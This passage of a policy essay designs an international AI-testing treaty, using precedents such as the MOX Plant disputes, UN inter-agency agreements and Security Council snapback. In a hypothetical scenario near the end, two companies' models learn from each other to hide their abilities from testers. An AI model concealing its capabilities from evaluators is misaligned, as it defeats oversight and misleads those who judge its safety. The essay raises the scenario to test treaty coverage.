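Critics object that this protects weak bodies as well as good ones. Fishing states have most of the influence in the fisheries organisations, and several of these organisations let members opt out of catch limits they dislike. The agreement also does not define "undermine", so a fisheries organisation could claim that a strict reserve undermines its authority, and a conservationist could answer that a reserve that rebuilds fish stocks helps the organisation do its job.

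The criticism is fair, but a conference could not have protected the fish either if the fishing nations had refused to join it. The agreement also requires its members to try to promote its aims when they vote in the other bodies. The United Nations has scheduled the first conference for 11 to 22 January 2027, so it is not yet known how well this works. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* lists arrangements for cooperating with existing bodies among the items that still needed preparation when the agreement took effect.

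In an AI treaty, a broad promise not to undermine existing bodies would mostly protect voluntary schemes. For example, a company could argue that a compulsory test undermines the OECD's questionnaire. Drafters could avoid this by protecting a body only on issues where it has adopted a binding rule and applies it.

### Agreements between organisations

A treaty between states cannot settle every detail of how two secretariats work together, so the organisations usually make a separate agreement. Article 57 of the UN Charter provides for linking specialised agencies to the UN. Under Article 63, the Economic and Social Council negotiates the terms and the General Assembly approves them. The IAEA and the OPCW have similar agreements with the UN, although they are not specialised agencies.

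The OPCW and the UN signed their agreement in October 2000. In it, the UN recognises the OPCW's responsibility for the ban on chemical weapons, and the OPCW confirms its duty to help with the Secretary-General's investigations. A supplementary arrangement covered the practical details in September 2012, six months before Syria asked for an investigation. An AI institution should likewise make its agreements before it needs them.

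The 1959 agreement between the WHO and the IAEA is more controversial. The WHO recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility for the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "without prejudice" to its own right to work on health. The two also agreed that if either plans a programme in which the other has a substantial interest, it will consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

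Campaigners argued that those last words let the IAEA, whose job includes promoting nuclear power, stop the WHO from studying the health effects of the Chernobyl disaster by withholding its consent. From 2007, some of them stood outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva every working day for ten years. They pointed out that the WHO had never published the full proceedings of its 1995 conference on Chernobyl. The WHO replied that the agreement did not subordinate it to anyone and that its agreements with other agencies contained similar clauses.

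The wording favours the WHO, since a duty to consult "with a view to" agreement is not a duty to obtain it. The WHO has also published work the nuclear industry can't have welcomed. In 2005 a group of UN bodies including both organisations publicised an estimate of up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed at Chernobyl. The WHO's own report a year later put the figure at up to 9,000 by including a wider population. But the campaigners' suspicion is hard to prove or disprove, because an official who expects a long argument with another agency may quietly drop a project, leaving no trace in the agreement's text or the archives.

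A better clause would set a deadline. The organisation that wants to act would consult the other and wait, say, 60 days for a reply. It could then go ahead, and would publish any objection with its results.

### Joint bodies

Two organisations that constantly need each other's expertise can create a joint body. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has expertise in farming and the WHO in health, so in the early 1960s they founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission to write food standards. Each organisation's governing body approved the commission's statutes, so they did not need a new treaty. Nearly every country now belongs to the commission.

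The commission separates scientific questions from political ones. Independent experts estimate how much of an additive or drug residue a person can safely eat. Government delegates then set a limit, but countries don't have to follow it.

The standards became more important in 1995, when new WTO rules required governments to base many food regulations on them. The EU, for example, allowed only one European species to be sold as "sardines". Peru, which exports a Pacific species, challenged this restriction because the commission's standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for its fish. The WTO ruled for Peru in 2002.

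Decisions also became harder to reach. In 2012 the commission voted 69 to 67 to set limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The EU and China, which opposed the limits, kept their bans. If trade rules gave an AI testing standard similar force, governments would probably fight over it just as hard.

A joint body cannot have powers that neither of its founders has. The OPCW and the WHO could already set up a committee on AI models for chemistry and biology to write test questions and publish advice, but it could not require a company to hand over its model, because neither organization has that power.

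### Reporting a breach to the Security Council

Many treaties leave serious breaches to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues explain that at the IAEA, a Board of Governors of 35 member states decides whether to report a country to the Council.

The Council's response to a report depends heavily on its permanent members. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. In June 2011 the Board reported Syria for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China voted against that report, and the Council took no action.

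Diplomats have found one way to word a resolution so that a veto cannot block action. When the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, its resolution provided that the sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. After a complaint, any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing continued relief, and no other member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Only four of the fifteen Council members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the procedure did not make those governments enforce them.

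The United States and China can both veto action by the UN Security Council, so referring violations of an AI treaty to the Council would be most useful against the countries that matter least to the treaty. Members would therefore need penalties they could impose themselves, as the OPCW's members did when they suspended Syria's voting rights without asking the Council.

### One nuclear plant before four tribunals

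The longest argument over who should decide about a single hazardous site concerned the MOX Plant at Sellafield, on England's north-west coast. A company owned by the British government ran the plant, which made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland, across the Irish Sea, feared radioactive discharges, accidents and the ships that would carry the material.

Ireland first sought the commercial details that the British government had removed from two published consultants' reports on the plant's economic case. It demanded them in June 2001 under the OSPAR Convention, which protects the north-east Atlantic. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, the tribunal found in July 2003 that members must provide environmental information, not just a procedure for requesting it. But it found that none of the fourteen categories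 of missing material was information about the state of the sea, so Ireland lost. The Irish government still claimed that the award had set an important precedent, according to Oireachtas (2006), a record from Ireland's parliament.

An EU directive on environmental information used similar wording to the OSPAR Convention. The arbitrators held that this similarity was meant to create consistent standards and did not give either set of legal remedies priority over the other (United Nations, *Proceedings pursuant to the OSPAR Convention*, 2003).

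Meanwhile the British government had approved the plant, and Ireland had begun a second case in October 2001 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Five arbitrators would hear it, but appointing them would take months, and the plant was due to start around 20 December, according to edie's *Ireland fails in attempt to prevent Sellafield MOX plant opening*. Ireland therefore asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), in Hamburg, to keep the plant closed in the meantime. ITLOS's *The MOX Plant Case (Ireland v. United Kingdom), Provisional Measures* records that Ireland applied on 9 November and the judges issued their order 24 days later, on 3 December. They let the plant open, but ordered the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution.

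Five days before their hearings began in June 2003, the arbitrators learned that the European Commission had announced it might sue Ireland, on the ground that only the European Court of Justice could decide such a dispute between two EU members. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Order N° 3* (2003), they suspended the case out of "mutual respect and comity" (courtesy between courts) and warned that two conflicting decisions would not help anyone. They also refused to limit the plant's discharges during the suspension. Ireland's attorney general had accepted that the discharges were not "of a significant magnitude".

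The Commission sued Ireland that October, with British support. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the European Court of Justice found that Ireland had broken European law. The parts of the sea convention Ireland relied on had become part of European law, so only the Court could rule on a dispute about them between two member states. The Court also found that Ireland should have consulted the European institutions before starting the arbitration.

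Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007, and the arbitrators closed the case on 6 June 2008, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *MOX Plant Arbitral Tribunal Issues Order No. 6 Terminating Proceedings* (2008). Almost seven years after the first claim, no tribunal had decided whether the plant was polluting the sea unlawfully. The plant never produced much fuel, and in 2011 its owner announced that it would close the plant, after the Fukushima disaster had left its Japanese customers with no use for the fuel.

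The sea convention had a clause for overlapping procedures. Under Article 282, if the two sides have already agreed to submit such a dispute to another procedure that ends in a binding decision, that procedure normally applies instead. The judges in Hamburg had thought at first sight that Article 282 did not block the case, because similar duties in different treaties exist separately. The European judges thought the European procedure took precedence. No single court could give an interpretation of the clause that bound Ireland, Britain and the Commission.

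The order to cooperate was modest, but it helped the most. The arbitrators found that cooperation had improved since December 2001, though the two governments still lacked secure arrangements for coordinating all the agencies involved.

### A sample division for testing AI models

Suppose states want a treaty on dangerous-capability evaluation, and nothing else. The five rules below are an illustration that no government has proposed.

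1. A committee of experts appointed by the members adopts the testing methods, by a two-thirds vote if they can't agree. It must consult the OPCW on chemical weapons, the WHO on disease and the IAEA on nuclear material. If they don't reply within 60 days, it may go ahead.
2. Each member makes its developers open their most capable models to two approved institutes, at least one of them foreign, before release and before wide use inside the company. The institutes may keep their questions secret.
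3. The institutes send the full results to the developer and its government. If a model passes a danger level set by the committee, they also send a summary to the treaty's secretariat within three days. The secretariat tells every member, leaving out anything that would help someone make a weapon.
4. The developer's government must reduce the danger or stop the release, and report what it has done within ten days. Any member may keep a dangerous or untested model off its own market.
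5. If two bodies claim the same task, or both refuse it, the secretariat names one to lead within two days. That body leads until a standing panel of three judges decides, which it must do within 60 days. No other tribunal may take the case, except the European Court of Justice in a dispute between EU members.

The rules leave testing to national institutes, which already know how to do it. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) argued in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* that the UN should concentrate on norms and consensus because it had little capacity for technical oversight. The secretariat under these rules could be small, since it passes on results and keeps track of deadlines.

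The exception in the fifth rule follows from the MOX case. The EU's AI Act already regulates model testing, so if Ireland and France disagreed about a test, the European judges would probably insist on deciding the dispute themselves.

Under the rule of conferred powers, the treaty's members could not assign work to the OPCW, the WHO or the IAEA just by naming them in it. Each organisation would need to accept its role in a separate agreement. Likewise, the panel's rulings would bind the treaty's members and its committee, but not other organisations that had not agreed to them.

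The high-seas agreement has a less adversarial way to settle questions of competence. Its conference can ask ITLOS for an advisory opinion on whether a proposal it is considering conforms with the treaty, according to Fietta's *The BBNJ Agreement enters into force*. An AI treaty could similarly let its members ask the panel for an advisory opinion before they act and before anyone has a grievance.

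### If a state refuses access

If a member cites national security to let its leading developer keep foreign testers out, it has broken the treaty under the second rule. The institutes then have no results to send, and the developer's government won't act against a company it is protecting.

The other members can still use the fourth rule, which lets them exclude an untested model without proving that it is dangerous. Like the sanctions on Iran, this exclusion doesn't need the affected state's consent. The developer would lose customers by refusing a test, and might press its government to reconsider.

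But the force of this threat depends on the size of the refusing state's home market. If the state were Norway, its developer could hardly survive without foreign customers. If it were the United States, hospitals and banks in many member states would already rely on the developer's model, and their governments would hesitate to cut them off. Exclusion would also not affect a model that the developer used only internally. And a state that had never joined the treaty would not be in breach of it by refusing.

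The treaty could make refusal harder to justify by offering a way to protect real secrets. Foreign testers might work in the developer's building, on its machines, and take away only the scores. A government that rejected even this would struggle to persuade others that secrecy was its only concern.

### If a danger is not on the list

Suppose testers discover a problem nobody expected. An American company's model and a Chinese company's model interact online while working for customers, and they learn from each other how to hide their abilities from testers. Neither model does this when an institute tests it alone.

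A treaty that listed cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control might not cover hiding abilities, just as the chemical schedules did not cover Novichoks. The members could avoid the problem by defining a dangerous capability by its possible effects, such as many deaths or the failure of essential services, and treating any list as examples. Hiding abilities would then count as a dangerous capability if it could conceal an ability that might cause such harm.

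The rules would tell everyone whom to contact, but they might not produce an answer. The committee would have no method for testing two companies' models together, and no institute would have a clear duty to develop one. Under the fifth rule, the secretariat could choose a lead institute within two days. That institute would still need both models, but each government would have to provide only its own developer's. If China had not joined, the institute might have only an ordinary customer's access to the Chinese model.

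A temporary assignment like this should lapse after a year unless the members renew it. Otherwise the secretariat could build up a large mandate through emergencies without the members ever agreeing to it.

### What the review clause must contain

The members would then have to decide whether to make the new task permanent, so the treaty needs a review clause. A promise to "review the treaty as appropriate" is not enough, because a state that likes the existing rules can always argue that a review is not yet appropriate.

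The review clause should set dates for reviews. Weapons treaties commonly hold one every five years, but every two years would suit AI better. The clause should also let a small number of members, perhaps a fifth, call an early review after a serious incident. For each review, the secretariat should have to publish a list of tests carried out, refusals, missed deadlines and disputes over which body has authority, so that members argue about the same facts. The treaty should fix the agenda so that a review cannot break down over its programme of work, as the Biological Weapons Convention's 2025 meeting did.

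Most importantly, the clause needs to let members change the rules even if one state objects. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the best precedent. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds all members without new ratifications. Members have used this procedure several times, reaching agreement without a vote. Adding a new group of chemicals requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

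An AI treaty could divide decisions in a similar way. A two-thirds vote of the members could change danger levels, deadlines and testing methods, or move a task to another body that had agreed to take it. A new duty, such as opening data centres to inspectors, would need each state's consent. The treaty should also let members take a task away from a body that does it badly, because a promise not to undermine existing bodies could otherwise prevent this.
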